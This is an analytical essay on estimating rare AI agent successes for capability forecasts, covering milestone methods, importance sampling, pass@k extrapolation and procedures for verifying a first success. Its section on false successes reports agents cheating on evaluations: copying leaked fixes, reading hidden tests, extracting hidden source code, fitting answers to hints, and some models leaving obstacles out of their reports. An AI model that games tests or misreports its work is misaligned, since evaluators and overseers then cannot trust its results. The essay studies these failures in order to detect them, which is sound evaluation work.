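In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues compared the milestone and expert methods with direct counts. They built ten tasks involving files, short programs and logic or arithmetic problems, and ran each one 100 times from start to finish and 100 times per milestone. Six tasks used GPT-4o and four used GPT-3.5-turbo. Both models are far behind current ones, so the results are evidence about the methods but don't show what agents can do today.

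Milestones waste fewer runs. Take a task with two milestones, each with a success rate of 1 in 20, for an overall rate of 1 in 400. In 100 end-to-end runs, about 95 stop at the first milestone and give no information about the second. There is a 78% chance that all 100 fail, which gives an estimate of zero. If the evaluator instead tries each milestone 100 times, at roughly the same total cost, there is only about a 1% chance that either count is zero. The researchers simulated both designs ten million times, and the milestone estimate had 9.5 times lower variance. Its typical error was 0.16 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for end-to-end runs, around a true rate of 0.25%. Adding further milestones helps less and less, and in their simulations eight did nearly as well as sixteen.

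On the real tasks, the accuracy of the milestone estimates depended on how they scored the end-to-end runs. They first counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone in the right order. Nine of the ten intervals from the milestone estimates then contained the rate found by direct counting. Next they counted any run with the right final answer, which is what matters in practice. Under this scoring, seven of the ten intervals missed the directly counted rate, and all seven estimates were too low. The table shows five of the tasks.

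| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Direct count, every step in order | Direct count, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a script | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 25% (33%) | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
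| Double a number repeatedly | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

Seven misses in ten slightly overstates the problem, because two of the intervals missed by less than two percentage points and the direct counts have sampling errors of their own. But the largest relative error was on the task with the lowest success rate, and forecasting first successes requires estimating low rates. For the script task, a forecaster using the milestone estimate of 0.1% would give someone with 100 attempts a 9.5% chance of at least one success, whereas the 3% rate found by direct count implies a 95% chance.

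The script task was also the only miss under the stricter scoring, but for a different reason. Only seven of 100 attempts passed its first milestone, all with poor work, and the agents that continued from that work rarely finished. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution instead raised the overall estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%. The end-to-end runs produced only one success in 100, which is too few to show which estimate is closer to the true rate. Even if the true rate were 0.3%, the top of the milestone estimate's interval, about a quarter of 100-run tests would produce at least one success. The choice of starting point can therefore change a low estimate by a factor of about forty, and checking that estimate takes the large number of end-to-end runs that milestones were meant to avoid.

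### Why other routes make the estimate too low

Multiplying milestone success rates counts only the successes that pass through those milestones in that order. Suppose an agent completes the planned route once in 400 attempts and reaches the goal some other way once in 100. Its true success rate is 1.25%, but the product of the milestone rates would be 0.25% even if each rate were measured perfectly. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 72%, while the milestone estimate implies 22%.

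The other routes in the test were ordinary. In one task, an agent that failed an earlier step still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing the answer to a later one. In another, the plan assumed a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour. Models sometimes gave the correct output of a long program without running it, or solved a step but did not submit it. In one of Google DeepMind's own tasks, the milestones put signing up for an online service before installing software, but an agent could do the two in either order.

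Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each step depends on the last, which suits the method, so the bias is probably larger on other tasks. Someone debugging a large program, for example, can fix the faults in almost any order, and an intruder may find a password that makes half of the planned steps unnecessary. Stronger models are also likely to find more routes that the evaluator didn't think of. If so, the bias grows as systems improve, which would make a trend in milestone estimates too flat and a date based on it too late.

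Milestones remain useful when there is essentially only one way to complete a task. In Google DeepMind's Bitcoin task, for example, an agent has to download the software before it can create a wallet, and create a wallet before it can generate an address. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses a more extreme example, the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving discs between pegs in which every correct position can be worked out in advance. The paper estimates the success rate per step from a random subset of steps and uses it to predict the chance of success and the cost of a million-step run, but few dangerous tasks are as regular as this puzzle.

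### Why expert bits are not a probability

The expert method did worse than the milestone method. All ten of its estimates were below the direct counts and had little relation to them. The experimenters ran it three times per task, with 16 options at each step. They left out failed runs, which should, if anything, have raised the estimates.

The expert method underestimates the success rate because it counts 1 bit of help, and so halves the estimate, even when the expert simply accepts the model's first suggestion. On the doubling task, GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert method put the rate at 0.4%. The task has eight milestones, and accepting the first suggestion at each would count as 8 bits of help, giving an estimate of 1/256, or 0.4%.

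Recalibration cannot fix this, because two tasks with the same number of bits can have very different success rates. Suppose an easy task takes few bits and a hard one takes many. Each trivial step added to the end of the easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least 1 bit but leaves the success rate almost unchanged. After enough of these steps, the two tasks have the same bit total, and no formula can convert that total into the right success rate for both. A different rule for assigning bits would lessen the problem, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would remove it.

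In one variant, the expert counts how many of the options would make progress, uses that share as the success rate for the step, and continues from the best option. Its estimates were much closer to the direct counts on most of the ten tasks. It gave 29.8% for the debugging task, against a direct count of 30%, but 24% for the freon task, where the stricter direct count was 58%. The variant also assumes that an option which makes no immediate progress never leads to success, which becomes less true as agents get better at correcting their own mistakes.

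Google DeepMind had hoped both to estimate dangerous abilities and to put upper bounds on them. In these tests, both methods usually gave estimates that were too low, and the probability of a human-written solution is low by construction. A low figure from any of these three measures is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe. A high figure deserves more attention, unless the evaluators started the agent from unusually good work.

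### Newer methods: measure where success is common

Statisticians have long had better tools for rare events, and Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators use them. Researchers have since adapted two families of these tools to language models.

Some methods multiply conditional probabilities without using hand-written milestones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies them over levels of a score and chooses the levels during sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does something similar with events of increasing severity. Both look for rare inputs rather than rare successes on a fixed task. For an agent, a score would allow any route to count as long as the score kept rising. The evaluator must be able to save a run partway and restart it with fresh randomness, a requirement that *Sequential Monte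 Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes for computer networks. This is possible with a simulated network on a virtual machine, but generally not with a live target or a laboratory culture.

The other family of methods is importance sampling. The evaluator samples from an altered model that shows the behaviour often, and weights each success by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights, counting failures as zero, estimates p. Suppose the altered model succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs, and each successful output is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. With plain sampling, the evaluator would need about 10,000 runs to see one success.

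*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) uses importance sampling to measure how often five small models answer harmful requests. The researchers shifted each model's internal activations so that it refused less often, then reweighted the results to correct for the shift. Their estimates matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for rates near one in 10,000.

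Importance sampling has a weakness similar to that of milestones. If the altered model rarely takes a route to success that the original model does take, the sample can miss that route and make the estimate too low. If the sample happens to include the route, a single success with an enormous weight can make the estimate far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Long tasks make the weights harder to control. If each token is 1% more likely under the altered model, a transcript of 10,000 tokens is about 10^43 times more likely, and small differences between transcripts dominate the estimate.

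A third approach is to extrapolate from models that comply more often. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended a small model with a copy altered to stop it refusing. They measured how often different blends complied with a harmful request, plotted the logarithm of that rate against the proportions of the blend, and extended the straight line to the original model. With up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling, this separated requests that the model answered at least once in 100,000 runs from those it never answered. The test shows that the method ranks requests well, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately. A reader pointed out that extrapolation can miss routes too. If the altered model mostly produces one insult, but the original produces a different one ten times as often, extrapolation gives the rate of the rarer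 insult.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested the rates themselves. In their main example, further training had taught a model to compare secret codes without leaking timing information, and a run failed if the model used a plain comparison instead. Two thousand runs typically contained no failures, and measuring the rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs. The researchers instead reversed the training's effect on the model's token probabilities, and kept going until failures were common. In a batch of 1,024 runs at that point, 124 failed. This count gives the failure rate there, and the token probabilities of the failed outputs show how fast the rate is changing, so one batch is enough to draw the line back to the trained model and estimate its failure rate.

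Across 41 such targets, with rates as low as a few in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting. The larger errors were on longer pieces of code, where one estimate was about eight times too low and another five times too high. Reweighting the same runs was less accurate when coverage was poor. For one target, the altered model's sample contained none of the programs that made up the real failures, and the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate.

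An estimate accurate to within a factor of three is good enough for many forecasts, and far better than an estimate of zero. But the evidence comes from short completions by a single 8-billion-parameter model, and the method requires full token probabilities from two versions of the model, which outside testers rarely get. All three of these studies also measured things that a model can easily do but that training has made rare, so undoing the training makes them common again. For a very hard task, there may be no similar version of the model that succeeds often. A developer might use a later, more capable checkpoint to estimate how often the earlier one would have succeeded, but a forecaster would get that estimate only after the more capable checkpoint had been trained.

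Researchers still check other estimation methods against direct sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a full set of rare-event methods on a tiny model that writes children's stories, and describes direct sampling as the only directly comparable method for its setting. When a test covers many tasks, evaluators can sample more efficiently by moving attempts from solved tasks to unsolved ones.

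### Putting a range into the forecast

For a long agent task, the forecaster will usually have some failed end-to-end runs and perhaps some milestone results, which together give a range for p. Suppose that 100 end-to-end runs all fail, and that the agent completes the first of two milestones in 10 of 100 attempts and the second in 3 of 100. Multiplying the milestone rates gives an estimate of about 0.3%, which is probably low because it ignores other routes. The failed runs put the upper bound at 2.95%.

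How much this range matters depends on N. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95% at the bottom of the range and over 99.9% at the top, so the forecaster can expect the system to succeed. With 100 attempts, the chance runs from 26% to 95%, which is too wide to tell whether success is likely. More milestone runs would make the lower figure more precise but wouldn't test other routes, so another 900 end-to-end runs would be more informative. If those runs all failed too, the upper bound would fall to 0.3%, and any routes that the milestones had missed could add little to the success rate.

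## Checking that a first success is real

Suppose one of those 900 extra runs succeeds. Before raising the estimate of p, the forecaster needs to know whether the system really did the task. A false success is an attempt that was scored as a success but did not show the ability in question. The rarer real successes are, the more likely a recorded success is to be false.

### Why rare successes are often false

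Write f for the false-success rate, the probability that one attempt produces a false success. The chance of at least one in N attempts takes the same form as pass@k:

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is 0.5%, 200 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. An error of this size hardly matters to an average, since a system that really succeeds 40% of the time would score about 40.5%. But it can supply the whole of a first success. The share of recorded successes that are real is

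p / (p + f)

With p at 0.1% and f at 0.5%, only one recorded success in six is real. This share doesn't depend on N, so more attempts don't improve it. For nine in ten to be real at this p, f would have to be about 0.011%, or one in 9,000 attempts. Showing that f is that low would take about 27,000 runs without a false success, so it usually takes less work to check each recorded success by hand.

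In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had each model generate at least 200 programs for each of the Python problems that OpenAI wrote to evaluate Codex. They then ran the programs that passed the original tests through a much fuller set of hidden tests. Programs from weaker models failed the fuller tests more often. This is a problem for forecasts of first successes, because they concern systems that are still weak at the task. False successes also limit how much an actor with a poor scorer can gain from repeated attempts. When the researchers set a penalty for accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though generating more attempts carried no penalty.

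### Where false successes come from

Some scorers accept wrong or incomplete work. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs that had passed tests for AI agents. In one run, an agent fetched a web page listing works of art but received only the opening words and none of the entries. It still claimed that a particular work was number 17 on the list, and got full credit.

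Agents can also succeed by finding leaked answers. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents repair real software, and on some tasks the project's stored history contained the official fix, which agents looked up and copied. During the training of *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model, agents found answers in grading files that were exposed too early and in datasets on public websites.

People sometimes reveal all or part of the answer to the agent. In a run that Luo and colleagues examined, the user had disclosed the first six characters of the correct result. The agent invented a constant to produce a result starting with those characters, and passed. A hint is an error only if it goes beyond the help that the forecast's definition allows, so evaluators need to record every hint they give.

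Finally, some systems deliberately cheat on the test. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured how often models cheated in 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Even at 0.8%, 200 attempts would have an 80% chance of including at least one cheat.

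The rate of cheating can also change sharply from one model to the next. Luo and colleagues compared two Anthropic models on 49 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both had passed. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 24% of the tasks and the later Claude Fable 5 on 73%. The next version, Fable 5.1, cheated on 11% of the tasks it was compared on, and GPT-6 Astra on none of 96. The researchers did not give every model the same access to the internet or the file history, which may explain part of the change. Still, a forecaster who plotted successes across these releases without checking them would partly be measuring changes in how often the models cheated.

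The formula for at least one false success assumes that the false-success rate f is the same on every attempt, but false successes cluster on particular tasks. In an audit of 4,352 Occamy runs, the developers confirmed four cheats, all from repeated runs of one task. The average rate across all runs was about 0.09%, but the rate on that task must have been far higher. A success on one task is therefore most suspect when the system fails on all the similar ones.

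### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same type of scaffold. The time horizon estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

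| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The first may be too low, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Dropping the runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping those runs also removes many that it would otherwise have failed. In the last figure, extracting an answer counts the same as working it out.

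The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the choice of scoring rule moves a forecast date by about a year and a half. METR had to look beyond its own test, and used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

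Some cheating is useful evidence for a forecast about cyber attacks. A model that extracts protected code from a test environment has shown a skill that an intruder could use, even if it hasn't shown the skill the task was meant to measure. Evaluators should record the cheat separately and then directly test the skill the model used to cheat.

### What 200 runs over kernel code produced

Repeated runs can produce a real discovery along with many false alarms. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes running OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The security researcher Sean Heelan had already found a use-after-free flaw in ksmbd by hand. In this type of flaw, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw and asked it 100 times to look for bugs of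 that type.

o3 found the flaw in eight runs and reported no bug in 66. Another 28 reports were false alarms. (These add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) So about 22% of the reports were right. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three runs of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. With counts this small, chance alone could explain the gap between any two neighbouring models in that ranking.

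Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times. It found the known flaw in one run. He noticed a report of a similar flaw in the output of the other runs, one he had not known about, in the code that handles logging off. That flaw was real, and the public vulnerability database OSV lists the kernel patches that fix it. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

An automatic scorer that checked for the known flaw would have marked the run that found the new one as a failure. Evaluators who read only the recorded successes can therefore miss a real first success as well as accept a false one. Even the expert's answer was incomplete, as Heelan learned from the new report that his proposed fix for the original flaw did not fully work.

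The 8% is the rate for a guided search, since Heelan named the type of bug, described the software, and included enough surrounding code to make the flaw visible. He tested whether o3 could find a flaw, not whether it could turn one into a working attack. A forecaster could count this result as a first success at finding unknown kernel flaws with this much help, but not at exploiting them.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

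False successes are not the only way to date a crossing too early. Evaluators often try several set-ups, with different prompts or tools, and report the best score. Suppose that ten set-ups all have a true success rate of 40% and each gets 50 runs. Any one of them has a 9.8% chance of showing 50% or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − (1 − 0.098)^10 ≈ 64%

The best of the ten scores averages about 51%. If the forecast counts a 50% success rate as reliable, the evaluators will more often than not announce that this threshold has been crossed when it hasn't.

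The bias is proportionally worse at low rates. If ten set-ups each have a true rate of 1% and are again run 50 times each, there is a 61% chance that at least one succeeds twice or more, which gives a measured rate of at least 4%. A forecaster who used 4% would estimate a 56% chance of success within 20 attempts, when the true chance is 18%.

Choosing the best set-up is reasonable, because some set-ups really are better and an attacker would choose too. But using the same runs to choose the set-up and to report its score is a mistake. If the chosen set-up's true success rate is 40%, it has less than a 1% chance of reaching 50% again in 200 fresh runs.

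The same caution applies to records set by new models, because a record is the highest of many noisy measurements. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, which means much of the apparent jump could have been noise.

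### A procedure for checking a success

Checking a first success starts with the transcript, the full record of what the system did. The final answer and the system's own summary are not enough. *BenchShield* (2026) studied 456 runs and found that agents often do honest work first and cheat partway through. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

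Reading every transcript by hand is rarely practical. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, language models read every run and people checked each cheat they counted. A run counted as cheating only if its commands showed that purpose, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they show.

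Human reviewers can still disagree about whether a success is legitimate. Two of the Scale AI researchers behind the audit of 3,810 runs independently labelled 39 of the runs and disagreed about legitimacy on five, with the same person always the stricter. Their automated judges' labels matched the human labels on all 31 runs where the two people fully agreed. By the bound for a run of zeros, finding no errors in 31 runs is still compatible with an error rate of 9%, and these were probably the easier cases. At least two people should review any success that decides a forecast.

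The next step is to close any leak and run the system again from a fresh start. Replaying only the original cheat can miss other leaks. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the official fix, and the replayed cheat failed. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. Fresh runs can also show that a system that cheated does have the ability. In a task to build a computer model of an industrial robot, three AI systems had passed by downloading a description of the robot. After the researchers cut off internet access, Claude Fable 5 passed without cheating in one of three attempts.

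The next check is to test the system on a variant that needs the same skill but has a different answer. OpenAI did this for Astra by rebuilding ExploitBench around recent flaws. AISI went further with a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no planted attack path and so no official solution to leak. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The 95% lower bound on Astra's success rate is therefore 78%. Luck is not a plausible explanation for that result, though a scoring fault could still affect every run.

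Last, evaluators should report all attempts, including pilot runs and abandoned set-ups. One success in 20 attempts gives an estimated success rate of 5% per attempt, which makes at least one success within 100 attempts nearly certain. If the evaluators left out 980 earlier failures, the estimate should be 0.1%, and the chance of a success within 100 attempts is 9.5%. They should also report how many runs reviewers rejected and the result under each way of scoring those runs, as METR did for Sol.

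Evaluators should also fix the number of attempts in advance. If they stop at the first success and estimate p as one divided by the number of attempts so far, the estimate is too high on average. When the true p is 0.1%, the estimates average 0.69%, because an early lucky success gives a very high estimate.

### If the success never happens again

Failure to repeat a success is strong evidence against it when successes are supposed to be common, but weak evidence when they are rare and there are few re-runs. If someone claims a success rate of 5% per attempt and 100 fresh runs all fail, the claim is almost certainly wrong, since a true 5% rate would produce that result only 0.6% of the time. But at a rate of 0.1%, the next success is expected only after about 1,000 more attempts, so 100 re-runs would all fail 90% of the time even if the first success was genuine.

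Each failed re-run is only weak evidence that the first success was false when p is low. A forecaster might start out thinking the success equally likely to be real, with p at 0.1%, or false, caused by a fault that has since been repaired so that no re-run can succeed. After 100 failures, the probability that it was real has dropped only from 50% to 48%. After 1,000 it is 27%, and after 3,000 it is 5%. If the fault is still there, a second success doesn't prove that the first was real, as the four cheats on one Occamy task show.

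Evaluators can often test what the system produced instead of running the system again. For example, they can try a recorded exploit on a clean copy of the machine or send a laboratory protocol to a second laboratory. The flaw in the logoff code was real no matter how rarely o3 found it. Some successes leave nothing to test, such as a correct guess at a password that the evaluators have since changed. If the transcript doesn't show whether such a success was real and thousands of re-runs are too expensive, the forecaster should give two dates, one that counts the success and one that doesn't.

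## Predicting success over many attempts from a few

After removing false successes, a forecaster has a count of real successes for each task, usually from tens or hundreds of attempts, but the attempt budget N may be in the thousands. The counts alone give pass@k only for k up to the number of attempts made. To estimate pass@k for larger k, the forecaster has to make an assumption about how p varies between tasks, especially how many tasks have a p close to zero.

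### The standard estimator and its limit

Suppose a system makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Chen and colleagues showed that estimating pass@k by substituting the measured rate, c/n, for p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a figure on average. Each extra success raises the estimate by less than the one before, so a lucky count raises it by less than an equally unlucky count lowers it.

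Their own estimator avoids this bias. It imagines drawing k of the n attempts at random and works out how often all k would be failures:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in 100 attempts, the estimator gives a pass@50 of 75%, while treating the measured rate of 2% as the true rate would give 64%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true pass@k. For a set of tasks, the evaluator averages the estimates for the individual tasks.

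The estimator is undefined when k is larger than n, such as k = 1,000 and n = 100, because both C terms are then zero. If a task has no successes, the estimator also gives a pass@k of zero for every k up to n, even when p is small but above zero.

Running the full number of attempts takes a lot of compute. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 competitive programming tasks with one model, or 1.4 million in all. Putting the average success rate across tasks into the formula would take less compute, but it overstates pass@k when tasks differ in difficulty, as both *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) point out.

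### Why the average rises so slowly

Brown and colleagues found that the average pass@k over a set of tasks often follows a simple curve, which they called an exponentiated power law:

average pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k^(−b))

The constants a and b differ between models and between sets of tasks. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every bug had been equally hard, 50 attempts would have fixed almost all of them. When a curve of this form is fitted to these two results, b is about 0.21 and the predicted success rate is only 76% after 10,000 attempts.

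When most tasks are solved, the formula implies that the share still unsolved after k attempts is roughly a × k^(−b), a power law. This is odd, because on any single task the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all fail is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Under a power law with b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share.

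*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law using 128 mathematics problems and 159 requests that models should refuse. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts. The power law appeared only in the average across tasks, because some tasks had a probability of success per attempt, p, very close to zero.

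After k attempts, a system has probably solved most of the tasks with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it, so the unsolved tasks are roughly those with p below 1/k. Suppose the number of tasks with p below a threshold halves each time the threshold falls tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01% to 0.001%. Each tenfold increase in attempts then halves the unsolved share, which is the power law with b = 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law at large k if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1).

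This also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small model, was an exception. It complied with every request within the allowed number of attempts. It had no group of requests with p near zero, and the share of requests it had not yet complied with fell faster than any power law.

It is uncertain whether dangerous tasks would show the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks with a range of difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to publish striking regularities. A dozen hand-picked attack scenarios may not have that range.

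### The Beta model

To turn this into a forecast, we need a distribution for p across tasks. Most researchers use the beta distribution, which served earlier as a prior for a single task. Its density is

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability one. The average p is α/(α + β). A small α puts many tasks close to p = 0.

A task with success rate p is still unsolved after N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by this term only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The average over all tasks is therefore a ratio of two such constants:

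share unsolved after N attempts = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

For large N this is close to

Γ(α + β) / Γ(β) × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The unsolved share falls as N^(−α), so α takes the place of b in the power law.

*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) gives the exact share in a form that is easier to interpret, as a product of N factors:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

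Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones did. After i failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + i). This chance drops as i grows because a task with many failed attempts and no successes is probably one of the hard ones.

If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, follows a Beta(0.3, 30) distribution across tasks, the first attempt at a randomly chosen task has a 0.99% chance of success. After 100 failures on that task, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 0.23%, and after 1,000 it is 0.03%. The table compares this set of tasks with one in which every task has the average p.

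| Attempts per task | Solved, under Beta(0.3, 30) | Solved, if every task has p = 0.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 35.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 65.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 82.6% | over 99.9% |

The two columns barely differ at ten attempts, so a short test wouldn't reveal the problem. By 1,000 attempts, a forecaster who used the average would expect nearly every task to be solved, when about a third would remain unsolved. Nearly three-quarters of the tasks in this set have a p below the average, and 39% have a p below 0.1%.

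The model can also serve as the prior for a single task if that task resembles the others in the set. For example, if a system has failed 100 times at a new task from the Beta(0.3, 30) set, its chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is 48%.

### Fitting the model to a small test

Before using a distribution such as Beta(0.3, 30), a forecaster has to estimate α and β from a limited number of attempts. The older approach was to compute pass@k for every k up to n, plot the results on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues list four faults in this method in a version of their paper revised in 2026.

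The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent. On a single task, the estimate for one k determines the estimates for all the others, unless every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded. The points also differ greatly in precision. For a task with p = 1% and 100 attempts, the typical error is 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 percentage points at k = 100, yet ordinary regression gives both estimates equal weight. Some sets of tasks don't follow a power law.

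The last fault matters most for long extrapolations. The power law holds only at large k, and a short test may show a different slope. Suppose the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The first term dominates early on, and a straight line on log-log axes through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.5% of tasks will be unsolved after 1,000. The true figure is 5.1%, because by then nearly all the remaining failures come from the second term, which falls slowly.

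Kazdan and colleagues instead fit the beta distribution directly to the counts. If task i has s successes in m attempts, the model gives that count the probability

C(m, s) × B(s + α, m − s + β) / B(α, β)

The model gives the success counts a beta-binomial distribution. The computer searches for the α and β that make the whole set of counts most probable, and putting those values into the formula for the unsolved share gives the forecast. A task with no successes needs no special treatment, because zero successes in 20 attempts and zero in 2,000 have different probabilities under the model.

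The fit works even if tasks get different numbers of attempts, so the evaluator can concentrate on hard tasks. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the task with the fewest attempts. More runs on a task that succeeds half the time would add almost no information about pass@1,000. For a related, simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues worked out the ideal split of attempts when the true success rates are known. Under that split, at k = 1,000, a task with p = 0.05% should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 1%.

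Tests of the new method used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 tasks, covering programming, mathematics and requests that models should refuse. In the main comparison, each method used 10,000 attempts in total, or 50 to 100 per task, to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. The new method was the most accurate across the models and sets of tasks, and for some models its squared error was less than a tenth of the others'. An earlier way of fitting the distribution, from Schaeffer and colleagues, consistently underestimated success at large k.

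The straight-line method did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. However, the version Kazdan and colleagues give has pass@k itself growing as a power of k, whereas the formula from Brown and colleagues can never predict a rate above 100%. The Kazdan result is therefore strong evidence against careless extrapolation but weaker evidence against the Brown formula.

How much the focus on hard tasks contributed is also unclear, because Kazdan and colleagues found its effect difficult to isolate in the real data. In a simulation with 64 tasks and an average of only four attempts per task, focusing on hard tasks cut the typical error at 1,000 attempts from about 0.4 percentage points to 0.2. But the simulated tasks had p spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is itself a beta distribution, so the model was bound to fit well.

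### A tenfold extrapolation that mostly worked

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran a similar test by repeatedly making requests that a model should refuse. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, in 12 settings that differed in the model, the way of asking and the judge. From 100 randomly chosen attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

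They fitted the same beta-binomial model but used only α from it. The forecast starts from the unsolved share that the evaluators observed after n attempts and scales it down:

unsolved after N = unsolved after n × (n/N)^α

If half the tasks are unsolved after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about a quarter will be unsolved after 1,000. Starting from an observed share keeps the forecast tied to the data when the beta distribution doesn't fit perfectly.

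The new method's average error over the 12 settings was 1.66 percentage points. Feng and colleagues also tested a baseline that puts each request's measured success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N to predict success over N attempts, and its average error was 12.04 points. The baseline predicts that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. In one setting, the true figure was 92.6%, while the baseline predicted 77.2% and the new method predicted 89.4%.

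Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The largest miss was a forecast of 82.5% against an actual 88.6%. For dangerous capabilities, forecasts that are too low would put the date a system reaches a threshold slightly too late. The test was fairly easy, since at least 72% of the requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts in every setting and the extrapolation covered only a factor of ten. A system that solves one dangerous task in 50 after 100 attempts would provide much less data to fit.

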